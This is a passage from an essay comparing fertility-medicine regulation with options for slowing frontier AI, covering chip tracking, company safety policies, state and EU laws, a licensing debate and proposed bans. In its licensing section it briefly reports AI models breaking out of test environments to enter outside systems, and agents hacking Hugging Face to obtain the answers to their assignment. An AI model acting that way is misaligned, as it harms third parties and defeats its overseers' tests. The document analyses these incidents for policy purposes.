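Some of Maas's cases come from the history of AI. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to applied computing. Maas also suggests that neural networks, the method behind today's models, may have arrived decades late because early funding and hardware favoured programs that follow explicit rules. AI slowed down when its pay-off was uncertain and a few public funders chose its direction, and neither condition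 holds now.

IVF has no military use, so when Britain or Italy forbade a treatment, it risked at most losing some patients and scientists to other countries. AI has obvious military uses. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) urges the United States to "create and sustain cyber overmatch", meaning a decisive advantage in computer attack and defence. Booz Allen is a defence contractor and would profit from that policy, so its report is better evidence that a market exists for these capabilities than that the country needs them. Still, a government that hears such advice will be slow to accept a halt unless it can check that its rivals have stopped too. Governments have given up militarily valuable technology before, as the abandoned nuclear programmes on Maas's list show, but they were giving up one weapon, whereas a general halt on AI would also mean giving up a civilian industry.

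### Doctors and public unease

When IVF arrived, medicine already had licences, ethics committees and disciplinary boards, which helped enforce fertility rules. California's medical board revoked the licence of the doctor who transferred twelve embryos to one patient. Chinese prosecutors had no criminal law against creating gene-edited babies, so they charged He Jiankui with practising medicine without a licence. Engineers don't need a licence to train an AI model, so regulators can't stop them by revoking one or prosecute them for working without one.

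AI Impacts found the same dependence on a profession in trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Drug companies did not go ahead without permission, probably because they would have lost their standing in medicine and perhaps their business. A norm can also be strong without an enforcer when a field is young. Climate scientists long avoided research on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. When the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. AI is well past the stage when a few senior scientists could make it taboo, because many people have built careers on it.

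AI Impacts suggests considering review boards for AI like those that approve medical experiments. Such boards tend to be cautious because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but seldom for refusing something that would have gone well. That caution appeals to anyone who wants AI slowed, but medical boards get their power from the law and from employers, and a company could ignore a board it had set up itself.

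Public unease about AI is widespread but differs from the unease about cloning. In the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 poll, most Americans wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement on its safety. That looks like the public aversion on Maas's list, but the question concerned a future system, and a person can give that answer and still use a chatbot for work. The closest parallel in fertility medicine is the 1978 Harris poll, in which most American women wanted IVF halted for further testing and even more wanted it available to childless couples. IVF became available without the halt. Cloning, which most Americans have long called morally wrong, never had a large group of satisfied users to argue for it.

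### Barnett and his critic

In a 2023 exchange, Matthew Barnett explained why he doubts that cloning is a precedent for AI. A supporter of a long halt had asked how many human clones had ever been born, in a world that is not a police state. The supporter argued that an equally strong taboo would form around general AI if people came to believe it would probably kill everybody. Barnett thought this possible but unlikely. The table lists his reasons alongside the supporter's replies and later evidence.

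| Barnett's reason | The critic's reply | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-funded companies are trying hard to build general AI, and none ever tried as hard to clone a person | Eugenics was also respectable until the Nazis took it up | Favours Barnett: revenue has grown into tens of billions of dollars |
| Cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, while training general AI may one day cost about one million, after which anybody can copy it | Governments can limit large training runs now and halt hardware progress before training becomes cheap | Mixed: frontier training still needs huge data centres, but copying is easy |
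| AI offers a larger and earlier reward | Disaster may come before the reward does | Favours Barnett so far, since companies are already earning the reward |
| The same chips run video games, so a taboo would have to cover harmless uses | Only very large concentrations of chips need a ban at first | Favours the critic: a few companies own most AI chips |
| Few people feel disgust at a chatbot | They may when AI controls robots that do their jobs | Unsettled: many people are worried, but they are not clearly disgusted |
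| The world will never fully agree that AI is dangerous, partly because an unsafe system may seem safe | Largely conceded: it is like asking for a lockdown in December 2019 | Favours Barnett: governments have not agreed |

The most important disagreement is about cost, because the critic's plan works only while training is expensive. Barnett's million-dollar figure assumes that a machine could learn what a person can with about 10^24 calculations. That is a guess about what may one day be possible, and the companies at the frontier spend far more. His argument about prices is stronger. If an international ban raised the price of chips to eleven times its old level, and prices then halved every two to three years as they have since 1945, the old level would return in seven to ten years. If developers also halved the computation they needed every nine months, the cost of training would return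 to its old level in about two years.

But both rates of progress depend on an industry that keeps spending. The critic expected a real halt to stop hardware development too, and engineers with no customers for better chips would have less reason to design them. AI Impacts describes something similar in nuclear power. Reactors got cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition from around 1970 cut the number of new plants. Engineers then had fewer chances to learn from building them. The comparison supports the critic if a halt covers most of the world's AI development, but if only one country halted, developers elsewhere would keep learning as before.

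### Watching the chips

AI has a physical bottleneck that fertility medicine never had. IVF needs a laboratory, a trained embryologist and equipment that thousands of clinics own. The chips for frontier training come from a few manufacturers and sit in a small number of very large buildings. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its customs-based estimates suggest that, since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Two governments acting together would have authority over roughly four-fifths of it. In contrast, even though 75 countries prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, a determined clinic could still find plenty of places to operate among the rest.

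Outsiders can already track much of the hardware behind AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* used financial reports, company disclosures and press coverage to estimate that the world's stock of AI chips is equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI also estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. In 2018, no one could have made a comparable count of the laboratories able to edit an embryo, and the scientists who knew about He Jiankui's plan told no authority.

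Such counts can miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, but this excludes chips obtained in breach of American export controls. It cites an estimate, with a wide margin of error, that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. That is less than 1 per cent of the stock of 15 million. Smuggling on that scale would matter little to a rule about the overall pace of AI, but 100,000 chips in one building could still train a powerful model.

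These figures help resolve the disagreement in the House of Lords, where Lord Markham said that a country could hide work on superintelligence and Lord Goldsmith said that governments could intervene at the chips and data centres. Lord Goldsmith is more convincing about frontier training in 2026, while Lord Markham's worry applies more to what happens after training. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models of at most a year earlier. A government that monitors large data centres can see a new ability coming, but within about a year of its arrival can no longer track it.

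The three-month lag defeats a limit on training that binds only the leading developers. But the companies that publish weights also need large numbers of chips to train their models, so a limit that held in both the United States and China would cover Kimi as well as its American rivals. The next developer to reach the same ability might then be years behind, since the countries outside such an agreement have less than a fifth of the computing power. The agreement has to hold from the start, however, because nobody can withdraw a model after its weights are public.

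### One family or many people

Newcastle Hospitals reported that by July 2025 the Newcastle programme had led to eight births after mitochondrial donation and 18 after embryo testing. A mistake would have been terrible for one of those families, but doctors could have learned of it and stopped before treating many more. For that reason, the HFEA could decide patient by patient, and the discovery that a mother's mitochondria can return led to caution rather than a crisis.

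A mistake with AI can reach many people at once. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which a downloadable model built working attacks on a browser with more than 200 million users. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, discusses "Black October", commentators' name for a wave of serious software weaknesses disclosed that month, as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He is cautious about how much it proves, because thefts from cryptocurrency companies were common long before AI, and the long hours security teams are putting in look to him like a system working as it should.

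The more harm a single violation could do, the more reliable a rule has to be. AI Impacts observes that the danger from nuclear power grows with the number of plants, so a rule that prevents most unsafe plants prevents most of the harm. A single AI system might endanger everybody. Suppose ten groups want to do something forbidden, and a rule has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one. If the groups are clinics that would each harm one family, the rule prevents nine-tenths of the harm on average. If one success is enough to harm everyone, the chance that at least one group succeeds is still 65 per cent (1 minus 0.9 to the tenth power). Italy's ban on donor eggs could reduce the number of treatments even if patients went to Spain for them every week, but a ban on an AI system that dangerous would fail the first time someone got around it.

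Delay does more harm with AI than with fertility medicine, for the same reason. Mitochondrial donation has led to about one birth a year, so the 87-month wait for it meant perhaps seven fewer births. If a general-purpose model would have helped researchers find a treatment for a common disease, delaying the model by a few months could lead to thousands of deaths, and few of those patients would know that a regulator's decision had affected them.

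## Which mechanisms can work for frontier AI

Nearly every mechanism societies have used on fertility medicine had a counterpart in AI by December 2026. Pollsters had measured public unease, companies had written safety rules for themselves, three American states and the European Union had passed laws, two members of Congress had proposed a ban, and governments had held four summits. The table compares what each mechanism did and depended on in fertility medicine with the situation in AI.

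| Mechanism | Effect in fertility medicine | Condition it needed | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | Little effect until organised groups took it up | A definite proposal that legislators could vote on | Only since 2026, and barely |
| Licensing | IVF grew tenfold, and forbidden uses stayed out of clinics | Premises to inspect, an activity the law can define, and no easy substitute | Partly: the data centres are visible, but the activity is hard to define and substitutes appear within months |
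| Withheld public money | Set back American stem cell research for some years, but hardly delayed treatment | Researchers with no other funder | No |
| Professional guidelines | Triplets became rare quickly and twins slowly; polygenic screening continued | Members who mostly agree, and an outside body that can punish the rest | Partly: there are few companies, but nobody can punish them for breaking a promise |
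| National bans | Stopped some patients and sent others abroad | Weak demand, or a high cost of going elsewhere | Not for one country alone; perhaps for the United States and China together |
| Summits | Gave officials a position to cite, but did not stop He Jiankui | A government or funder that turns the advice into a rule | Not yet |

Withheld funding needs little discussion. Frontier AI companies live on customers and investors, so governments have no grant to refuse.

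### Polls and data-centre ballots

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 people in late September 2026, 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8 per cent thought it too slow. Eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.

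Labow also found that Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to call technological innovation an important aim of policy. A politician can satisfy the public's wish for the technology and ignore its wish for delay, as with IVF after the Harris poll of 1978. The AI poll gives politicians little reason to compete over the issue, because 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to handle it well, while 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more and 21 per cent the Republicans.

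On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. These votes had a more direct effect than polls because they are binding. But opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution, so a company that pays for its own power station and recycles its water could meet those complaints and still train any model. A company that one town refuses can also try another, much as Italian couples went to Spain for fertility treatment. If enough places refused, the shortage of sites would slow all training, whether or not it was dangerous.

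Neither the poll nor the ballots have yet produced a rule on models. California had passed its frontier AI law a year before either, and Illinois had passed one in July. General unease may have helped those laws pass, but in the history of fertility regulation, how widely people shared an opinion mattered less than having a clause ready and no organised opposition. The British Parliament banned commercial surrogacy agencies within about a year of the Warnock report because both conditions held. AI companies are very well organised, and proposals to limit the models themselves reached Congress only in the autumn of 2026.

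### Promises that companies make to themselves

A safety framework is an AI company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels that each required certain precautions, an idea borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the sentence that mattered most to outsiders, in which Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company could not keep up with its own precautions.

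Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy on 24 February with a third version, which dropped the promise to pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call it the most significant update so far. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced a fixed trigger with more flexible responses, and that an executive said it made little sense to make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

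People dispute how firm the promise ever was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant accepts that Anthropic let people think it had bound itself. Another replies that this was more than an impression, because Anthropic employees had told him so on more than a dozen occasions and had invited him to hold the company to it.

Anthropic (2026) calls the policy voluntary, and four further revisions had taken effect by 8 July. By comparison, Parliament has thoroughly revised the 1990 fertility Act only once in 36 years. Frequent revision has advantages when the technology moves this fast, and some of the new material is stricter about openness. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and for outside reviewers to examine them. But the policy can hardly bind Anthropic if the company can rewrite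 it in a few weeks.

The other leading companies had left themselves similar room. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind has written that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt them. American fertility clinics faced the same problem in reducing twin births, because a clinic that transferred one embryo at a time risked losing paying patients to a clinic that transferred two. The biologists who halted some experiments before the Asilomar conference found it easier to stop because few of them had anything to sell.

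In 2026 the companies began to ask for help with this problem. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a July letter in which employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary. Over nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) lists obstacles including competition at home and with China, the pursuit of profit, and President Trump's opposition. It also points out that each company could have slowed down on its own at any time.

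Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that companies give outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops so that they could watch safety work as employees do. He immediately committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. These evaluators would see much more than an HFEA inspector, who visits a clinic about every two years. But they could not close anything, whereas a clinic can lose its licence because of an inspector's report.

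On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities during training and use, an internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should assess the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee all of it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding and thought the companies should police themselves.

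#### Six weeks

The clearest case of a company slowing itself came on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). No security incident had forced the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) adds that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, may extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused general release of new advanced models.

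Amodei argues that six weeks is a lot when the American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. It is a little under half of the 93 days by which the best downloadable model trailed the closed ones in December 2026. The delay is a real slowdown that nobody ordered. Its cost to Anthropic is harder to judge. The company had joined the stock market less than two weeks earlier, and its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have valued the caution or thought the delay too short to matter, and one day's share price isn't enough to tell which.

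Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. The effect on pace is small. Suppose a new model makes the company's research 20 per cent faster. During the wait, researchers using the old model do 14 days' work instead of the equivalent of 16.8, so they lose just under three days. If the new model doubled their speed, they would lose 14. The rule therefore delays research most when AI speeds it up most, which is when the rule's supporters would want the delay.

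Amodei defends all this as part of a "Race to the Top", in which good practice at one company spreads to others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that recruits tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take an interest in it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz, a critic who follows the companies closely, likes the recruiting story but objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to stay influential, which makes others race too. He considers even the best current practice far from adequate.

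Fertility medicine gives more reason for hope about voluntary rules. In March 1985 British scientists and doctors set up a licensing authority with no legal power, and five years later Parliament turned it into the HFEA. The signatories of the White House accord accept that it may eventually make sense to write their measures into law. But British researchers agreed to supervision under the threat of Powell's bill, which would have made much of their work a crime. The AI companies signed their accord with a president who does not want new rules, and they face no comparable threat if they gradually stop following it.

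### Four laws and no licence

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of a critical safety incident within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So if Anthropic dropped a pause commitment today, California could only require it to publish the revised framework and explain the change.

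New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at $65 billion a year. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and also requires an independent audit every year from 2028, which the other two laws do not.

The European Union's AI Act has stronger sanctions. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine such developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, or nearly $2 billion for a company with $65 billion in revenue.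 It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which is a serious power when customers use the model through the company's own service but nearly useless once people have downloaded it.

None of the four laws requires a company to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. The European Act comes closest with its rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, which require a developer to check that a system complies with the Act before selling it. In most cases the developer does this check itself. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

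American legislators have tried to go further. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained a similar prohibition, which was dropped when the governor had the text brought closer to the law California had since enacted. Even these clauses left the company to judge the risk and face a lawsuit if it judged badly, whereas a clinic regulated by the HFEA must get permission before it acts.

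The HFEA, the British regulator, can take away a clinic's licence but cannot fine it, whereas American states can fine a company but cannot stop it.

China shows that prior approval of AI is possible. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a generative AI service to the public, and hundreds of services have done so. Officials mainly check that the service will not produce politically forbidden content, and the requirement has not kept Chinese developers from publishing some of the best downloadable models in the world. The British Act similarly restricted uses of IVF while the technology spread.

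In June 2026 Amodei asked for something nearer to the British model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his essay making the case, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard. His November essay names five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the whole frontier. He would let states go further and would leave companies liable in court even if they had obeyed every rule. A company near the front gains when rules also bind its rivals, but that doesn't make his proposals wrong, and the liability clause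 would expose Anthropic to lawsuits too.

OpenAI published its own blueprint in June, calling for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, to become the government's main judge of frontier systems and to measure how far AI is improving itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint reads as a list of duties, when the most important ones depend on earlier steps that OpenAI leaves out. The HFEA had an easier start because by 1991 a voluntary authority had been reviewing embryo research for six years, and inspectors knew what a well-run laboratory looked like. There is still no agreed test for whether a company can keep control of an AI model.

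### An "FDA for AI"

In late 2025, Shapira moderated *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate between Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, and Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The motion was the institute's call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public wants it, but within minutes the debate turned to licensing, and whether AI should need approval in advance, as medicines do from the Food and Drug Administration.

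Ball began with the problem of defining superintelligence, which any statute banning it would have to do. He imagined a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, reasoned about law better than any lawyer and sped up AI research, and he expected one by about 2030. Such a system would be superintelligent by many definitions but might endanger nobody, and legislators trying to ban dangerous systems would probably ban it too.

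Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. It could list the harms that society will not accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require companies to show independent experts that their systems will not cause them. He said nuclear regulators already work this way. They require a reactor's builder to calculate that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years on average, and they leave the design to the builder. He expected companies to compete to meet the standard first, as drug companies do.

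Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He put the number of American victims at over a hundred thousand, which is far too high. The drug harmed around 10,000 children worldwide, mostly in Europe. Few were in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept refusing to approve it without better evidence. The accurate history supports his argument better, since it shows that requiring approval in advance prevented a disaster that countries with weaker rules suffered.

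Ball's second objection was that AI is too general for this. An aircraft regulator checks many specific statements, such as what metal the turbine blades contain, rather than asking for proof that a plane will never crash. He doubted that anyone could make comparable statements about a system that can do almost anything. A regulator of such a system would need either a very narrow task or enormous authority, and he expected politics to push it towards the second. He would not worry much about the verdicts of a regulator that asked only whether a model would take over the world. But a board with union representatives and other interested groups would also ask whether a model might put people out of work, and could block one that was good for the country.

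The HFEA's record is a fair test of this prediction and mostly contradicts it. Parliament gave the regulator a narrow task in 1990, and 36 years later the common complaint is that its powers are too narrow to deal with add-ons, online firms and prices. It had the advantage, however, that an embryo outside the body is easy to define. Ball is more persuasive when he argues that regulators lock in the assumptions of their time, as the FDA did when it built its system around large trials that suit personalised treatments badly. British regulations on mitochondrial donation have the same problem, because they permit only two named techniques, so a third would be unlawful even if it proved safer.

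Ball's third objection was that a ban could create a monopoly. He argued that nobody can find out whether a superintelligent system is safe without building at least parts of one. Under a ban, only a specially approved group could do that, and it might become a government-backed cartel with a dangerous amount of power. Ball most feared tyranny, in which a few people control the decisive technology, and he thought licensing made it more likely.

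Fertility medicine has had small monopolies of this kind. Newcastle was the only clinic in Britain licensed for mitochondrial donation, and it published nothing about its patients for eight years. Australian law allows a trial at a single clinic. These monopolies did limited harm because a clinic that treats a few women a year has no power over anybody else. The only licensed developer of superintelligence would have great power over other people, so a licensing law for AI would need to require publication and outside access from the beginning, which the British regulations did not.

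Ball preferred to let people use a technology, compensate those it harms through the courts, and write standards from experience. He conceded that courts cannot deal with the worst cases, since a company whose model helped cause a pandemic would go bankrupt long before paying for the damage. For those cases he wanted controls at physical bottlenecks, such as requiring DNA manufacturers to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Tegmark agreed that learning from mistakes had worked for cars and fire. He thought it failed once a single mistake could be final, as with hydrogen bombs, which governments don't let people buy and leave to lawsuits afterwards.

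Much of their disagreement comes from their different estimates of the risk. Ball put the chance that AI takes control and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01 per cent. Tegmark thought the chance of losing control was over 90 per cent if governments did nothing. A licensing system that halved the risk would remove 45 percentage points on Tegmark's figure and 0.005 on Ball's, a 9,000-fold difference, so Tegmark would accept almost any regulatory burden to get it and Ball very little. They were quite close on Tegmark's minimal version, which would only require a company to make a quantitative case that its system will not overthrow the government. Ball said he would be open to requiring some guarantees based on tests, depending on the details.

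Ball also doubted that any of the big companies would release a model that looked likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide had not known what it would do. The companies have since reported unexpected behaviour by their own models. Mascellino counts four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes another case, in which over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment.

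These incidents happened during testing, so a rule requiring approval before release would not have prevented them. The FDA's authority over an edited embryo begins when a doctor transfers it to a woman's uterus, whereas a British laboratory needs an HFEA licence before it does any research on a human embryo. The British research licence is the better model for an AI system that can do damage from inside the laboratory, and an AI licence would have to cover training and testing as well as sale.

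### Outlawing superintelligence

In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligence permanently, whereas the Future of Life Institute's statement would allow a ban to end under certain conditions. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI, create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and direct the government to seek similar bans abroad. Congress has not passed it.

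Sanders described superintelligence as an artificial mind smarter than any human and "capable of operating independently beyond our control". Examiners can test the first half of that definition by comparing a model with the best human mathematicians or lawyers, but they might learn whether it could operate beyond human control only when it did. The bill therefore also outlaws systems with certain "precursor" traits, so that the law applies before anyone has built superintelligence. The magazine Reason replied that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Ball had predicted this difficulty, and it is growing. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence.

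Hardly anybody defended cloning babies, but the American cloning bills failed because legislators disagreed about a precursor, embryos that were cloned for research and would never become babies. Most people would probably agree to ban a machine that escapes human control. But its precursors are products that companies sell and that hospitals and programmers use, so far more people will defend them than defended research cloning.

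In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI building better versions of itself without human guidance), a priority for the next Congress. The ban is close to Amodei's speed limit, so Casar, who campaigns for prohibition, and Amodei, who heads a leading AI company, now want to restrict the same activity, although Amodei calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

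The definition depends on the words "without human guidance". Ball argued that every general-purpose technology has helped to improve itself, as when people use computers to design computers. Tegmark answered that people had always been part of the loop and had kept it slow. A law could therefore require a person to approve each step. But if a laboratory's agents proposed 1,000 changes to a model every day, one engineer who spent 30 seconds on each would approve them all in a little over eight hours. The laboratory would comply with the law even though the engineer understood very little of what was approved. Warnock avoided this sort of argument by choosing a number of days. A compulsory waiting period like the one Anthropic is trying has the same merit, since an inspector with access to the company's records can check whether 14 days have passed.

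Substitutes would also weaken a ban in one country, because downloadable models are only three months behind the frontier. The bill's clause on working with other countries therefore matters more than any of its domestic prohibitions.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, at the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy any model they could not keep below those thresholds. The companies included Anthropic, which removed the pause commitment from its own policy 21 months later, and Zhipu AI, the Chinese company whose downloadable model later caught up with restricted American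 ones in cybersecurity.

Later summits moved away from safety. The organisers of the Paris summit of February 2025 replaced "safety" in the title with "action", and the American and British governments declined to sign its declaration. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 was about "impact" and ended with another non-binding declaration.

The germline editing summits kept to one subject, and their statements grew firmer, from "irresponsible" in 2015 to "unacceptable at this time" in 2023. The statements did not stop He Jiankui, but they gave Russian officials a position to cite when Denis Rebrikov wanted to follow him. The New Delhi declaration has no comparable sentence that an official could cite in 2026 to refuse an AI company's request.

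In the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, more than 300 prominent people asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, with robust means of enforcement. The organisers suggest examples without endorsing any particular list. One is a ban on letting AI make nuclear launch decisions, which the United States and China have already accepted in principle. Others concern weapons that kill without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, and the release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

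The CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna signed the call, although she had not joined the 2019 appeal for a moratorium on editing babies. OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security and Zhipu AI (under its newer name, Z.ai) also signed. The call had broader support within the AI industry than He Jiankui's critics could have claimed among fertility companies.

By early December 2026, with less than a month left, governments had not agreed on any set of red lines with means of enforcement. The organisers had called their goal feasible because red lines are a minimum that even rival states can agree on. That seems too optimistic, given that the cloning treaty failed because some governments insisted that it also cover research cloning. A list of red lines runs the same risk if states have to accept all of it together. A government willing to give up AI control of nuclear weapons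 may refuse to give up mass surveillance.

Amodei's plan for international agreements avoids that problem by taking them one at a time. According to ABC News, he thinks the easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have the United States and its adversaries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI improves itself. He compares this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other, and argues that a country would lose little by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast.

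Missile treaties worked partly because each side could count the other's launchers from space. Satellites can find data centres, and two governments have authority over roughly four-fifths of the world's AI computing power, so an agreement between them could cover most of the hardware. Checking what the chips are doing would still require inspectors or records inside the buildings, and neither government has offered the other such access.

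The two countries took a smaller step in September 2026, when the White House announced after a Chinese state visit that they would have a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other. In 2018, several scientists knew what He Jiankui was planning but had no office to report it to.
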